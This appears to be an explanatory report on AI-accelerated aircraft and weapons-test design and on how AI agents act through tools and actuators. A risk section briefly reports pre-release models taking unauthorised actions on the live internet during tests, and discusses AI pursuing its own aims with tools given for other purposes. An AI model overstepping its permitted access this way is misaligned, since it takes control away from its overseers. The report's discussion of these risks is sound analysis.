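# AI in weapons and aircraft design, and how AI agents act through software, people and robots

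## What does it mean for AI to speed up engineering and to act on the world?

Engineers use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to speed up parts of aircraft and weapons design, mainly the calculations. Companies and laboratories now also connect AI models to email, payment systems, web browsers and laboratory machines, so that a model's output changes something outside the computer that runs it. People who write about the risks of AI discuss these two uses together because they worry that a system that could both design powerful hardware and get it built would depend much less on people than ordinary software does.

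### From requirements to production

Engineers work in a design cycle, in which they propose, analyse, build, test and revise a design. For a large machine they repeat this cycle many times, first on computers and later with physical hardware, with formal reviews between stages. Suppose an airline wants a new propeller-driven airliner for short regional routes.

The airline starts by setting **requirements** in a request for proposals, which states how many passengers the aircraft must carry, how far, from what length of runway, at what cost and by what date. The bidders decide the aircraft's shape. According to Embry-Riddle's *Principles of Flight Vehicle Design*, a university textbook, early requests can contain combinations of targets that no single aircraft could meet. The engineers' first job is to find these conflicts.

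Next comes the **concept**. A small team decides what sort of aircraft this should be: its rough weight, the size of its wing, the number and type of its engines. The team works from simple formulas and from records of earlier aircraft, because there is not yet a definite shape to simulate. Each requirement rules something out. Take stall speed, the lowest speed at which the wing can still hold the aircraft up. For a required stall speed V, the weight W that each unit of wing area S may carry has a ceiling:

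W/S ≤ ½ρV²C

Here ρ is the air density and C is the wing's maximum lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift a wing of that shape can produce. Because V is squared, halving the stall speed cuts the permitted load on each square metre of wing to a quarter. An aircraft that uses a short runway therefore needs a large wing, which adds drag and weight. Engineers plot all such limits on one chart and pick a point that satisfies them with some margin.

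In **preliminary design** the team fixes the outer shape, sizes the main systems, tests models in a wind tunnel and makes the first cost estimate that the company will stake money on. In **detailed design** engineers size every part, run the finest simulations of stress and airflow, plan the manufacture and release drawings to the workshop. Raj's Virginia Tech course slides, *Purpose & Process* (2024), put about 1% of a project's people in the concept stage, 9% in preliminary design and 90% in detailed design. Yet a 1991 chart that Raj reproduces from the US Defense Systems Management College shows nearly 70% of an aircraft's lifetime cost already committed by the end of the concept stage. That figure is rough, because the chart is old and its time axis is not to scale, but it fits Embry-Riddle's account, in which designs that fail a later review usually do so because of a choice made at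 the start.

Then the company builds one or more **prototypes** and begins **testing**, on the ground and in the air. Pilots and engineers measure performance, handling, structural behaviour and engine installation, and compare the results with the predictions. They can still adjust control software or reshape a fairing at this stage, but they can hardly move the wing. When a layout is unusual enough, engineers may fly a small, instrumented flight test vehicle much earlier, solely to gather data. For example, they flew the subscale X-48 in 2007 to test a body that blends into the wings.

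Certification runs alongside much of this work. *How it Works* (2026), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists seven phases. The manufacturer presents the project, the FAA fixes the exact rules the design must meet, and the manufacturer writes a plan for proving compliance with each rule. FAA staff audit the factory, inspect the prototypes and oversee flight tests, and then the agency issues a type certificate, which approves the design. In the last phase, the manufacturer has to show that it can build the same aircraft repeatedly to receive a production certificate. *Aircraft certification*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the proof of compliance as the longest step, with tests such as bird strikes and fatigue loading. EASA allows five years for large aircraft, with extensions. The FAA puts certification at five to nine years for a new type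 and three to five for an amended one.

The armed service that orders a missile or a combat drone instead tests it against the requirements and decides whether to accept it. The weapon counts as a fielded system only when the maker has produced it in quantity and delivered it to its users. News reports can blur the difference between a prototype that flew once and a fielded system.

### Why analysis takes so long

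An aircraft's properties depend on one another. The airflow determines the forces on the wing, and those forces determine how strong the structure must be. A stronger structure weighs more, so the wing must produce more lift, which adds drag, and the engines need more power to overcome it. Bigger engines need more fuel and produce more heat that must be carried away, and on a propeller aircraft the slipstream also changes the airflow over the wing. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) gives the example of a change to the wing's geometry, which alters drag, loads and engine demand all at once.

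Embry-Riddle works through a small case with numbers. An electric drone must carry a 1 kg camera for an hour. Everything on board except the battery weighs 3.1 kg, and cruising takes about 180 watts. The energy that the battery must hold is

E = Pt / (ηf)

where P is the cruise power, t the flight time, η the share of the battery's energy that reaches the propeller shaft (0.70) and f the share that the drone may use before it lands with a reserve (0.80). That comes to 321 watt-hours. At 240 watt-hours per kilogram the battery weighs 1.34 kg and the whole drone 4.44 kg. Now let the designers add 0.6 kg of small extras. The heavier drone needs more power, 220 watts in the textbook's estimate, and so a battery of 1.64 kg, and the total rises to 5.34 kg. An extra 0.6 kg has become 0.9 kg, and the new weight pushes the power up again.

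Where this ends depends on the mission. If cruise power rises in proportion to weight, the battery on these figures always makes up about 30% of the drone, the loop settles near 5.3 kg, and every kilogram added elsewhere costs about 1.4 kg at takeoff. Ask for a two-hour flight and the battery's share doubles to 60%, so that the same kilogram costs 2.5. At about 3.3 hours the battery would have to be the entire aircraft, and there is no solution at all. (This still leaves out the stronger wing that a heavier battery would need.)

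For a full-sized aircraft, the steps in the loop take far longer than a line of arithmetic. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) divides the air around the aircraft into a grid of small cells and solves the equations of flow across them. Finite element analysis similarly divides the structure into small pieces to find stresses. Preparing a grid for a new shape can take many weeks, according to Embry-Riddle, and the results apply only to that shape. Different specialists run each simulation, and each group waits for numbers from the others. They repeat the process until the numbers agree. Design teams draw diagrams to track which calculations feed into others.

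Design problems sometimes surface late. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and had to place them differently relative to the wing, which changed how the nose pitched when the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing kept the layout and compensated with control software called MCAS. The FAA spent about five years on the certification, and MCAS later contributed to two fatal crashes.

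So far, using AI to speed up engineering mostly means shortening turns of this loop. Two examples are surrogate models, which are fast learned approximations of slow physics simulations, and generative design, in which software proposes many candidate shapes to meet stated requirements. A project described in Missouri S&T's *Advancing Aerospace Innovation Through Generative Artificial Intelligence* combines the two. Embry-Riddle's view is that such tools speed up calculation and search but "do not determine feasibility", and that careless users can miss violated constraints behind impressive output. This is a teacher's judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests asking which stage got faster when someone claims that AI has cut design time by a large percentage, since a faster simulation does not shorten the fatigue test.

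### How a program that writes text can act

A language model takes in text and produces text. Left to itself, a model that writes "I have sent the email" has sent nothing.

An ordinary program, separate from the model, turns the model's text into action. Along with the user's request, a developer gives the model a list of tools, which are software functions it can call, with each one's name, purpose and required inputs. If the request requires a tool, the model produces a structured message, the tool call, which names the function and fills in the inputs. The developer's program reads the call, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, uses the weather as its example. A user asks about Paris, the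 model calls a weather function with "Paris" as the location, the program fetches the temperature, and the model reports it in a sentence.

So there is always some code between an AI agent's request and the action, and whoever runs that code can make it refuse a call, cap a payment, or wait for a person's approval. If they include none of these checks, the call takes effect at once.

The weather function can be replaced with functions that run commands, edit files or operate a web browser, and the program can repeat the exchange for as long as the model keeps making calls. The result is an AI agent, an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions, seeing the results and choosing again. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of this research, argue that any such system should be described by four parts: the model, the software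 around it, the environment in which it operates, and the person or institution that sets the goal and grants the authority. The separation is useful because the parts vary independently, so a highly capable model may have no permission to act and a mediocre one may have a company's passwords.

An actuator is anything through which a system changes the world outside itself. The weather function is a tool but not an actuator, because looking up the temperature in Paris changes nothing. A function that issues refunds, another of OpenAI's examples, is an electronic actuator because it moves money from the shop to the customer. A robot arm that lifts a vial from one rack to another is a physical actuator. A model can call both in much the same way, with a function name and some inputs, but the consequences differ a good deal. In a laboratory, sensors are noisy, instruments drift out of calibration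 and liquids spill, and Zhu and Cai point out that there is no general equivalent of restoring a saved copy. Language models have already planned and run selected chemical experiments on automated equipment, though in the cases Zhu and Cai review, people had chosen the goal and limited the tools.

The distinction between electronic and physical actuators is also blurry, because an agent can cause physical changes using only electronic ones. For example, it can email a drawing to a machine shop and pay the invoice, and a few days later the shop has made the metal part. Open standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) make it easier to connect agents to outside tools and services.

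### Why risk writers join design and reach

The machine-shop example shows why the two subjects belong together. An AI would need engineering skill to design something new, and connections to software, people or robots to get it made. If an AI designs superb engines but can only hand over the drawings, people still control every later stage and can examine the drawings, object to them or decline to build. An agent with a bank account and a robot arm but no engineering skill can order or assemble only what somebody else has designed. The worry is about a system with both, because each stage it takes over leaves one fewer at which a person might stop it. In the most extreme version of the argument, it would need no human hands at all. The airliner's stages give some idea of how much it would have to take over.

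Discussions of how AI speeds up engineering and acts on the world often mix two dangers. One is that people use AI to make weapons. They choose the aim, however much of the work the AI does, so the danger depends on who they are and what they intend. The other is that an AI acts on its own aims, pursuing something that nobody with authority over it asked for, perhaps with tools that people gave it for another purpose.

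Real cases can fall between the two. Zhu and Cai cite an August 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed that some of its pre-release models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests that it ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The models took these actions to carry out tasks that people had set.

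## How do AI tools shorten design work?

Engineers use AI to shorten the design cycle mainly through surrogate models, generative design, and AI agents that set up the engineering software, run it and read the results. Each removes a different delay, and some systems now combine all three.

### Surrogate models

Suppose a team is choosing a wing for the regional airliner and describes each candidate by a few numbers, such as span, sweep and thickness. The team picks 400 combinations spread across the range it will consider and runs a full flow simulation of each. It then uses the results to train a neural network, which means a program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its drag and pressure estimates for those shapes are close to the simulated values. The team can then enter a new shape and get an estimate almost at once, without preparing a grid or solving the flow equations.

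The speed-up looks enormous until one adds the cost of training. Let each simulation take 10 hours of computer time, the training 200 hours and each query one second (all invented numbers). A query is then 36,000 times faster than a simulation. But the team has already spent 4,000 hours on the training simulations and 200 on the training itself. The surrogate has paid for itself only after Q queries, where

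Q = (N·s + T) / (s − q)

Here N is the number of training simulations, s the time for one simulation, T the training time and q the time for one query. Because q is tiny, this comes to about N + T/s, or 400 + 20 = 420 shapes.

For a team comparing 100 wings, simulating them all is faster, taking 1,000 hours instead of the 4,200 needed with a surrogate network. For 5,000 wings, simulation would take 50,000 hours, about twelve times as long as using the surrogate, which would still take about 4,200. A faster network would hardly shorten this, since nearly all of those hours are spent on the simulations used to train it.

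Even this calculation favors the surrogate. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) uses the same formula but leaves out the time spent trying other network settings, so its true break-even point is higher. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026), a review, proposes a stricter test that compares the surrogate with an ordinary simulation of the same accuracy. If a coarse one-hour simulation were as accurate as the surrogate, the team in the example would need 4,200 queries to break even. The review also lists published speed-ups of 26,000 times for car aerodynamics and 700,000 times for carbon dioxide storage, and notes that neither figure accounts for producing the data or training the surrogate.

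The method soon saves computer time when each design needs its own long search. *Physics Enhanced Deep Surrogates for the Phonon Boltzmann Transport Equation* (2025), which deals with materials that must conduct heat to a chosen degree, puts the break-even point at about four designs, because an optimiser would otherwise have to run the slow simulation many times for each one. The method can also save calendar time when it doesn't save computer time. A team with a hundred machines could finish the 4,000 hours of training runs in under two days, before anyone needs an answer, and then compare wings during a meeting.

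Company announcements tend to report only the favorable figures. Otto Aerospace, which aims to begin testing its Phantom 3500 business jet by 2027, has trained a model on flow simulations and wind-tunnel data. According to AVweb's *Otto Aerospace Touts AI Aircraft Design Tool*, the company claims that the model cuts design evaluations from months or years to a single day. Chomsky's *Northrop Grumman uses AI to cut spacecraft design time* describes a surrogate model that predicts how a spacecraft's exhaust strikes nearby surfaces. Northrop Grumman says that the model gives predictions in seconds instead of days, a factor of thousands, and cuts development time by a factor of 100. The announcement omits the resources used for training, and the gap between the two figures suggests that much of the development work lies outside these predictions.

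### Why surrogates fail outside their data

An ordinary surrogate predicts results from a pattern fitted to its training shapes, without using the laws of airflow. Its estimates are usually good for shapes that fall between those it was trained on. For shapes outside that range, nothing keeps the estimates consistent with the physics, but the surrogate produces them just as quickly.

*Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy surrogates lose on unfamiliar vehicles. It tested five surrogates, trained on 436 simulations of one family of road cars, on four other sets of vehicles: production cars, sport utility vehicles and two kinds of simplified test body. For a network called Transolver, the error in surface pressure was about 4% on the original family and 73% to 104% on the other sets. A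 model that predicted zero pressure everywhere would score 100%. The sets also differed in air speed, scale and simulation software, so shape alone does not explain the higher errors.

Training on ten extra simulations of the new vehicles greatly reduced Transolver's error, to between 10% and 26%. But across the five surrogates, a fresh network trained on the same ten simulations did better than the adapted one in 23 of 40 comparisons. The extra training also made predictions for the original cars worse. In one case, Transolver's error on those cars rose from 4% to 35%.

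Broader training helps surrogates with unfamiliar shapes. In *AeroZoo* (2026), Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA simulated 3,815 flows around seven families of shapes, including cars, aircraft and machine parts, in eight kinds of surroundings, such as open air or a narrow tunnel. When they left the machine parts out of the training data, the best surrogate's error on those parts barely changed. When they left out certain kinds of surroundings, its error there rose by 3.8 to 8.4 times, and it did worse than the crude assumption that the air moves evenly everywhere.

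More data reduces the error slowly. On one set of car simulations, Sharpe and colleagues found that each doubling of the training data cut the error by about 12%, while using a network nearly eighteen times larger changed it by less than 3%. At that rate, halving the error would take about forty times as many simulations, but they estimate that the error would stop falling long before then, about a fifth below the level the network had reached.

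An optimiser picks the shapes with the best predicted performance, so it tends to choose ones whose performance the surrogate model overestimates, often at the edge of its training data. Engineers therefore check the chosen shapes with the full simulation, and any estimate of the time saved should include those runs.

### Generative design

A surrogate model predicts performance from a shape. Designers usually start with the required performance and need a shape, and engineers can train a generative model to generate shapes from those requirements.

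Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TurboAgent*, did this at the Chinese Academy of Sciences for compressor blades, the rotating blades that squeeze air inside a gas turbine. They describe each blade by 21 numbers: seven at the root, seven at mid-height and seven at the tip, covering angles, length, thickness, bend and sweep. During training, a program adds random noise to a known blade in many small steps until no trace of the blade is left. Partway through, the noisy blade is

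x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where x is the original blade, ε is the noise and a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the steps go on. The network receives x′, the step number and the blade's known performance: how much air it moves, by how much it raises the pressure, and how efficiently. Training adjusts the network until its estimate of ε has the smallest possible squared error.

To design a new blade, an engineer enters the required performance. The program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the network's estimate of the noise until it is left with 21 numbers describing a blade that should perform roughly as requested. Different starting noise gives a different blade, so the engineer can generate several candidates for one requirement and drop those that are unsuitable for other reasons.

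Du and colleagues had the model design a blade for each of 100 random performance targets that were not in its training data, and then ten blades for each of three of those targets, for 130 designs in all. They first scored the designs with a surrogate, and the results matched the targets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99 on every measure (an R² of 1 is an exact match). When they then simulated the airflow, R² fell to about 0.98 for airflow and pressure and 0.92 for efficiency, which is still close agreement. The surrogate's scores were probably higher because it had learned from the same database as the generator. The reported "success rate" of about 95% is the share of simulations, 124 of 130, that settled on a valid answer, not the share of blades that met their targets.

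Every blade in the database is a variation on one prototype, so the model can propose other variations but not a different kind of compressor. It also designs only for the requirements it is given, which in this case were three measures of airflow performance and did not include strength.

Engineers can also use a surrogate to guide the generator as it produces a shape. With little computation, the surrogate estimates which small change would improve the predicted performance, and the program adjusts the shape accordingly. *Dflow-SUR* (2025), which develops a method of this kind for aerodynamic shapes, warns that surrogates interpolate well within the range of their training data but become much more uncertain outside it. The guidance is therefore less reliable for shapes unlike those in the training data.

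### Agents that run the software

Before a simulation can start, someone has to load the shape, divide it into cells, specify the material, mark where the loads act and choose the solver's settings. Afterwards, someone has to extract the few numbers that matter from very large files. An AI agent can do much of this work by using the tool calls described earlier to run mesh generators and solvers, but the solver still computes the physics.

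Du and colleagues built TurboAgent, in which a language model, DeepSeek V3.2, reads a request in ordinary words and passes the work to specialised agents that generate blades, estimate their performance with the surrogate, improve them and simulate them. In the main demonstration, the request was for a compressor moving 15.2 kilograms of air a second at a pressure ratio of 1.62 and an efficiency of 0.88. The system made ten blades, ran airflow and stress simulations, narrowed the set to four, calculated how those would perform away from the design point, and recommended one. People typed the requests, and the system worked without human intervention between them.

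Du and colleagues report that the whole process takes about 30 minutes on 30 processor cores, compared with "several weeks" for conventional work. They did not time a human team, so the weeks are an estimate. The 30 minutes is also the simulation time for a single operating condition, while the final choice relied on maps that cover many conditions. The result was evaluated by solvers and the agent, not by an outside engineer.

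A test inside a company covered a much smaller task, with more careful checks. In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) worked with the engines division of GKN Aerospace, which makes jet-engine parts in Sweden. An engine manufacturer had changed a neighbouring component and sent new loads for a structure at the rear of the turbine, which GKN had to put into its strength analysis. The file format, the units and the names of the connection points had changed since the previous delivery, and the manufacturer now wanted one force component multiplied by 1.04. An ordinary script would have crashed on some of these changes and missed others without warning.

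The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the company's written procedure, spotted all four differences, wrote a conversion script and ran the company's tested software. It was right in all 10 runs. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues determined this by comparing the final loads with a reference result that a company expert had checked. They also had a language model inspect each script for the four corrections, and the expert reviewed the model's assessments.

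Ten successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that an agent's true success rate is at least 74%. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues use the rule that if an agent passes k runs out of k, the lower bound at that confidence level is 0.05^(1/k). To support a claim of 90%, the agent would need 29 straight passes, and for 99% it would need 299. All ten runs also repeated the same case.

Two engineers at the company used the agent on that case and reached the same answer. One approved its seven-step plan, then inspected the script and the output files. The other, who was new to such tools, asked for one step at a time and checked each before going on. The researchers did not measure whether either engineer saved time, and the task did not include drawing shapes or meshing. The researchers also had to add steps that experienced engineers knew but the company's written procedure left out.

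AI tools have had less success with work that involves geometry. *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Zhejiang University that looks up design handbooks, proposes concepts, writes the code for a 3D model, runs simulations and tunes the dimensions. The researchers tested it on a gas-turbine blade, the column of a machine tool and a heat sink. Experts judged four of its five concepts valid for the blade, three of five for the column and all five for the heat sink. By the researchers' own scoring, the agent automated 70%, 82% and 78% of the simulation work, respectively.

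People were left with much the same work each time. The agent could load a model, set the material and start the solver, but it struggled to pick out the right surfaces on a complicated shape, so people had to select the ones where loads and supports apply. Its simulations revealed some shortfalls. For example, the first column bent by 31 micrometres under load when the limit was 25, and the system passed it on for adjustment.

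Only one of the four studies timed engineers with and without the tool. In *LLM-based Visual Code Completion for Aerospace Geometric Design* (2026), Yong, Marsh and colleagues at the University of Southampton built an assistant for software in which engineers define a wing by wiring blocks together on a screen. The assistant, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, suggests blocks and connections, and the engineer previews each suggestion before accepting or rejecting it. An aerospace expert wrote 18 tasks with finished solutions, and two experienced Airbus engineers worked through them, half with the assistant and half without. The engineers dropped any task that ran past its time limit.

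| Tasks | Without assistant: average time, completed | With assistant: average time, completed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34 seconds, 6 of 6 | 78 seconds, 6 of 6 |
| Medium | 62 seconds, 4 of 6 | 172 seconds, 4 of 6 |
| Hard | 259 seconds, 2 of 6 | 173 seconds, 5 of 6 |

The assistant took nearly two minutes on average to work out a solution, longer than the engineers took to do an easy task by themselves, but it helped on the hard tasks, where they often got stuck. Each figure in the table comes from two people doing three tasks, and the tasks done with the assistant differed from those done without it. The engineers always did the unaided tasks first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Both said they would use such a tool again, though they found its reasoning confusing. Yong and colleagues knew of no large aircraft maker that had announced such an assistant in commercial use.

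### Known errors

Some proposals look reasonable but could not work. In the Zhejiang study, the experts rejected only one blade concept, a tungsten-alloy turbine blade that had no internal cooling and relied on external spraying. In the column, the agent misplaced the internal ribs, and only 40% of the code it wrote for them was usable.

A worse case appears in TurboAgent's demonstration, where the stress solver gave the four finalist blades peak stresses between 3.95 and 15.3 gigapascals. The agent recommended a blade at 10.6, calling the stress "high but manageable". Ti-6Al-4V, a titanium alloy that Du and colleagues use as an example of a blade material, begins to deform permanently at about 0.88 gigapascals at room temperature, according to Pradas-Gómez and colleagues. The recommended blade's stress is twelve times that, and even the least stressed finalist's is more than four times.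 The stress calculation may contain an error in units or scale, and the blades may be sound. Either way, an engineer would have questioned the stress figure, but the agent wrote a justification for it, and Du and colleagues print the recommendation without comment.

Wrong boundary conditions are harder to see. These are the conditions a simulation takes as given at its edges, such as where air enters and how fast, which walls drag on it, and which surfaces of a part are fixed and which carry load. If they are wrong, the solver accurately solves a different problem. Sharpe and colleagues found that placing the same car in a tunnel with ordinary walls raised its drag by 13%, a change that a picture of the car would not show. In the GKN case, software that read pounds of force as newtons would have finished normally with every load wrong by a factor of more than four. Guo's agent could not pick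 out the surfaces on which these conditions are set, so that is a bad step to hand over without a check.

None of the four studies of agents included physical tests. Sharpe and colleagues describe how errors accumulate in a surrogate. The equations differ from real air, the simulation only approximates the equations, the surrogate only approximates the simulation, and unfamiliar problems add more error. The close match between TurboAgent's blades and their targets is evidence about the later approximations, not about how well the equations describe real air. The equations include a simplified model of turbulence, and engineers have to make a new blade and run it on a test rig to find out how far off that model is.

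## What has been designed with AI, and how much time was saved?

Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, engineers in the United States and Russia announced several designs made at least partly with AI, most with a figure for the time saved. Reduced-size versions of a test vehicle from the US nuclear weapons laboratories have flown, and so has an uncrewed strike aircraft. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran two small jet engines. An engine layout from GE Aerospace and some Russian wing ribs exist only on computers. The figures are hard to compare because each team began and ended its measurement at a different point in the work, and some also used 3D printing or reused older components.

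### Aires Tide

The US nuclear weapons laboratories test warheads in flight by launching close copies, without the fissile material, from missiles or aircraft and recording how they perform. The test vehicles cost $1–2 million each, according to Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and the laboratories have to fit their tests into the armed services' crowded schedule. Aires Tide is a cheaper vehicle that the laboratories designed and built themselves. The 11-foot (3.4-metre) cone measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would meet on its way to a target.

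NNSA (2026) announced the vehicle in June as the first product of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme that links the national laboratories' supercomputers with AI. The vehicle is for flight tests and is not a weapon. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the team made it as a concept demonstrator and does not plan to put it into production.

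Williams described the design process in an article on the defence website War on the Rocks. The article also defends the agency's wish to develop nuclear weapons faster. Laboratory engineers entered specifications for the vehicle and its payload, and the computer returned thousands of options. Simulations on El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, narrowed these down. The engineers and the AI model then refined the design over many rounds. People made the final choice and checked it against the original requirements.

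The AI model could start simulations itself. Daniel Turner, who leads the project at Sandia, explained in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the team had connected the model to its simulation software, much as the agents in the previous section run solvers through tool calls. If an engineer wants a structure that holds the payload in a certain place without heating up on the way through the atmosphere, the model runs simulations, compares the results and offers several designs. Turner said this saved engineers from spending "99%" of their time setting up such runs. He surely didn't mean that figure literally, but setting up simulations is slow, so it is plausible that the model saved time there.

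Williams describes the model as a leading commercial one that the government licensed and ran on classified computers with no connection to outside networks. Its developer configured its safeguards for national security work. SIGNAL Media lists it as "OpenAI Version 3", probably meaning OpenAI's o3. An industry team spent most of a year at Los Alamos National Laboratory installing it on another supercomputer, Venado. That was longer than the whole Aires Tide project, so the project's schedule cannot include all of the installation time.

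Williams calls AI the vehicle's "principal designer". Sandia says more specifically that the team used AI tools to design the internal shape and structure, including where to put the sensors and power distribution, and to improve how the vehicle handles heat and stress. Neither explains who chose the outer cone, so the label "AI-designed" in Sandia's announcement fits the inside of the vehicle better than the whole.

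The printing saved time in a way that is easier to trace. The printer spreads a thin layer of metal powder, melts the required pattern with eight lasers, and repeats. The team divided the cone into seven rings that fit inside one another like Russian dolls and printed them all together in a stack only 18 inches high. Suppose each ring has n layers, spreading one layer takes time r, and melting all the metal takes time m. Then

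one ring after another: 7nr + m

all seven nested: nr + m

Nesting doesn't change how much metal the lasers have to melt, but the machine spreads powder only a seventh as often, and the operators set it up once instead of seven times. Sandia reports that the whole structure took less than six days to print, and SIGNAL Media puts it at four or five. Hollow cones can be nested whoever designs them, and neither Sandia nor Williams credits the AI with the idea. The schedule also depended on having the right machine. SIGNAL Media reports that outside companies could not print the body at the size and speed the team needed, so the team used a government facility in Albuquerque that had opened in February 2026.

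Sandia says it designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, and that this would normally take about two years. That is a speed-up of almost five times. Aerospace Testing International reported that the five months included flight tests, but the same article dates one of the balloon drops to 19 May. The tests Sandia counted were probably on the ground, since it mentions testing smaller versions at its own site. The May drops came about seven months after the October start. If the usual two years ends with a flight, the speed-up to that point is between three and four times.

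Reports also differ on what the team dropped. NNSA announced two successful tests in which "the vehicle" fell from 32,000 feet over the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, but gave no scale. Sandia describes the vehicle in the 19 May test as a 1:2 scale version. According to SIGNAL Media's interview, the team dropped two smaller versions from a hydrogen balloon and recovered one of them. None of these sources reports a flight of the full-size, 11-foot version, which Sandia sent to the National Mall in Washington for public display.

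The drops were also much gentler than a weapon's flight. An object that falls from height h without air resistance reaches the speed

v = √(2gh)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. From 32,000 feet (about 9,750 metres) this is about 440 metres a second, or 1.3 times the speed of sound at sea level, and air resistance would have kept the real speed lower. A warhead from a long-range missile enters the atmosphere at around 7 kilometres a second, some sixteen times faster, and gets far hotter. SIGNAL Media mentions sensors for shock and vibration on the dropped vehicles. The drops therefore tested whether the vehicle falls stably and records data, but they could not show whether its structure survives the heat that the AI had helped the engineers to plan for.

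NNSA says the vehicle was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". A sevenfold speedup would cut two years to about three and a half months, but Sandia's figure is five months, so the factor of seven probably covers only part of the work, perhaps just making the vehicle. Sandia also gives a factor of 15 for the vehicles' cost, which would bring a $1–2 million vehicle down to roughly $70,000 to $130,000. Williams expects "perhaps a tenfold reduction" in the cost of each flight test. Both cost figures could be right, because a flight test has costs that a cheaper vehicle does not change. Turner said the laboratories have cost and time records from earlier work to compare with, but they have not published the comparison or estimated how much of the saving came from AI and how much from printing.

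Turner said the hard part was getting laboratories in different places to share design files and keep up with one another, not the technology or the mechanical engineering.

### Venom

The makers of another fast project credited manufacturing with its speed and hardly mentioned AI. On 17 February 2026, Mach Industries, a weapons start-up founded in 2023, and Divergent Technologies, which designs and 3D-prints vehicle structures, announced a prototype strike aircraft called Venom. According to Divergent (2026), the aircraft went from concept to flight in 71 days, less than half the time Sandia gives for Aires Tide.

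The companies built on earlier work. Mach set the requirements and overall layout, and took the avionics (onboard electronics) and simulation software from systems that had already flown. Defense Daily's *Venom Prototype Flew 71 Days After Design Start* reports that the propulsion system was also derived from an existing one. Mach had some practice at developing products quickly. It says it took four products from concept to flight test in 18 months, or one every four and a half months if it developed them one at a time.

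The new part was the airframe. Divergent designed it digitally and printed the wings, fuselage, skins and control surfaces as large single pieces of aluminium. An ordinary airframe has hundreds of parts, and workers need purpose-made tooling to shape them and hold them in place for assembly. This tooling can take months to make and may have to be remade if the design changes. Divergent's printers and assembly robots don't need design-specific tooling, so its engineers can change a wing by editing its design file.

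Divergent does use some AI. Army Recognition's *U.S. tests Venom autonomous strike aircraft after 71-day development cycle* (2026) describes AI-enabled engineering software, developed by Divergent, that adjusts a structure for strength and ease of manufacture before printing. This software may well have shaped Venom's airframe. But the companies' announcement does not mention AI, although a defence start-up in early 2026 had strong commercial reasons to mention it. Most of the speed probably came from the reused systems and the printed structure. Some of Aires Tide's speed may well have come from printing too, since Venom's makers moved faster and did not credit AI for any of their speed.

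It is less clear what the 71 days cover. The companies say "concept to flight", and Divergent's chief executive, Lukas Czinger, says "inception to flight". Alex Lovett, a Pentagon official quoted in the same announcement, says "flight-ready prototype", which could mean an aircraft that had not yet flown. Defense Daily reports that the period ran from the start of design to a flight test. Most of these statements suggest that the period ended with the first flight, and Lovett may have been speaking loosely. The companies gave no start or end date. Army Recognition puts the first flight on 17 February, but that is the date of the announcement. It is also unclear how much work Mach had done on the concept before the count began.

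3D Printing Industry's *Divergent and Mach Deliver Venom Flight-Ready Prototype in 71 Days* gives 12 to 24 months as the usual development time for aerospace components. By that measure Venom was five to ten times faster, but this compares components with a whole aircraft that used existing components. Divergent's general claim is only that its system speeds up new development programmes by two to five times.

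Venom is a prototype. The companies have not said what its range, payload, endurance or cost is, or described any weapons for it. Mach says it has won a production contract but has not disclosed the customer or the quantity. Divergent says it will make thousands of airframes a year.

### The JARVIS Challenge

A student competition at MIT in spring 2026 came closer than Aires Tide or Venom to showing what happens when some engineers rely on AI and others avoid it. In the JARVIS Challenge, 31 undergraduates in seven teams tried to design and build a small jet engine with AI as their main engineering partner. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* gives the target as 50 to 100 pounds of thrust on ordinary jet fuel, in five runs of 60 seconds each.

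The students could use machine shops, outside suppliers, professional design software and effectively unlimited AI. They used the language models through an MIT platform that let the organisers see every prompt and its cost. Staff oversaw safety and reviewed progress each week but did not give answers. For example, Professor Zoltan Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, might ask a team whether it knew what a rabbet fit was (a stepped joint that keeps two parts centred) and say no more.

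MIT AeroAstro says that the teams had four weeks to design, build and test an engine. But according to a photo caption in MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026), they had four weeks to design the engine and to build and test a small version of its combustor, the chamber where the fuel burns. The caption fits the results better. One team withdrew by the end of the first week, and three became finalists. By the end of May, two teams had tested complete engines. One engine, from a team called 811 Crew, produced net thrust. The other, from Fast and Fractured, stopped when its rotor rubbed against the housing and seized. MIT has not said how much thrust the winning engine made or whether it completed five runs, and it has not given the start date needed to work out the total time.

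AI helped students most at the beginning, when they used it to summarise textbooks, learn the design software, make spreadsheets and compare possible designs. One team set up an AI agent as its project manager. The Fast and Fractured team relied heavily on AI to choose among engine layouts and produced a workable design, though none of its members had worked on gas turbines before. It was the only finalist whose small combustor lit on the first attempt.

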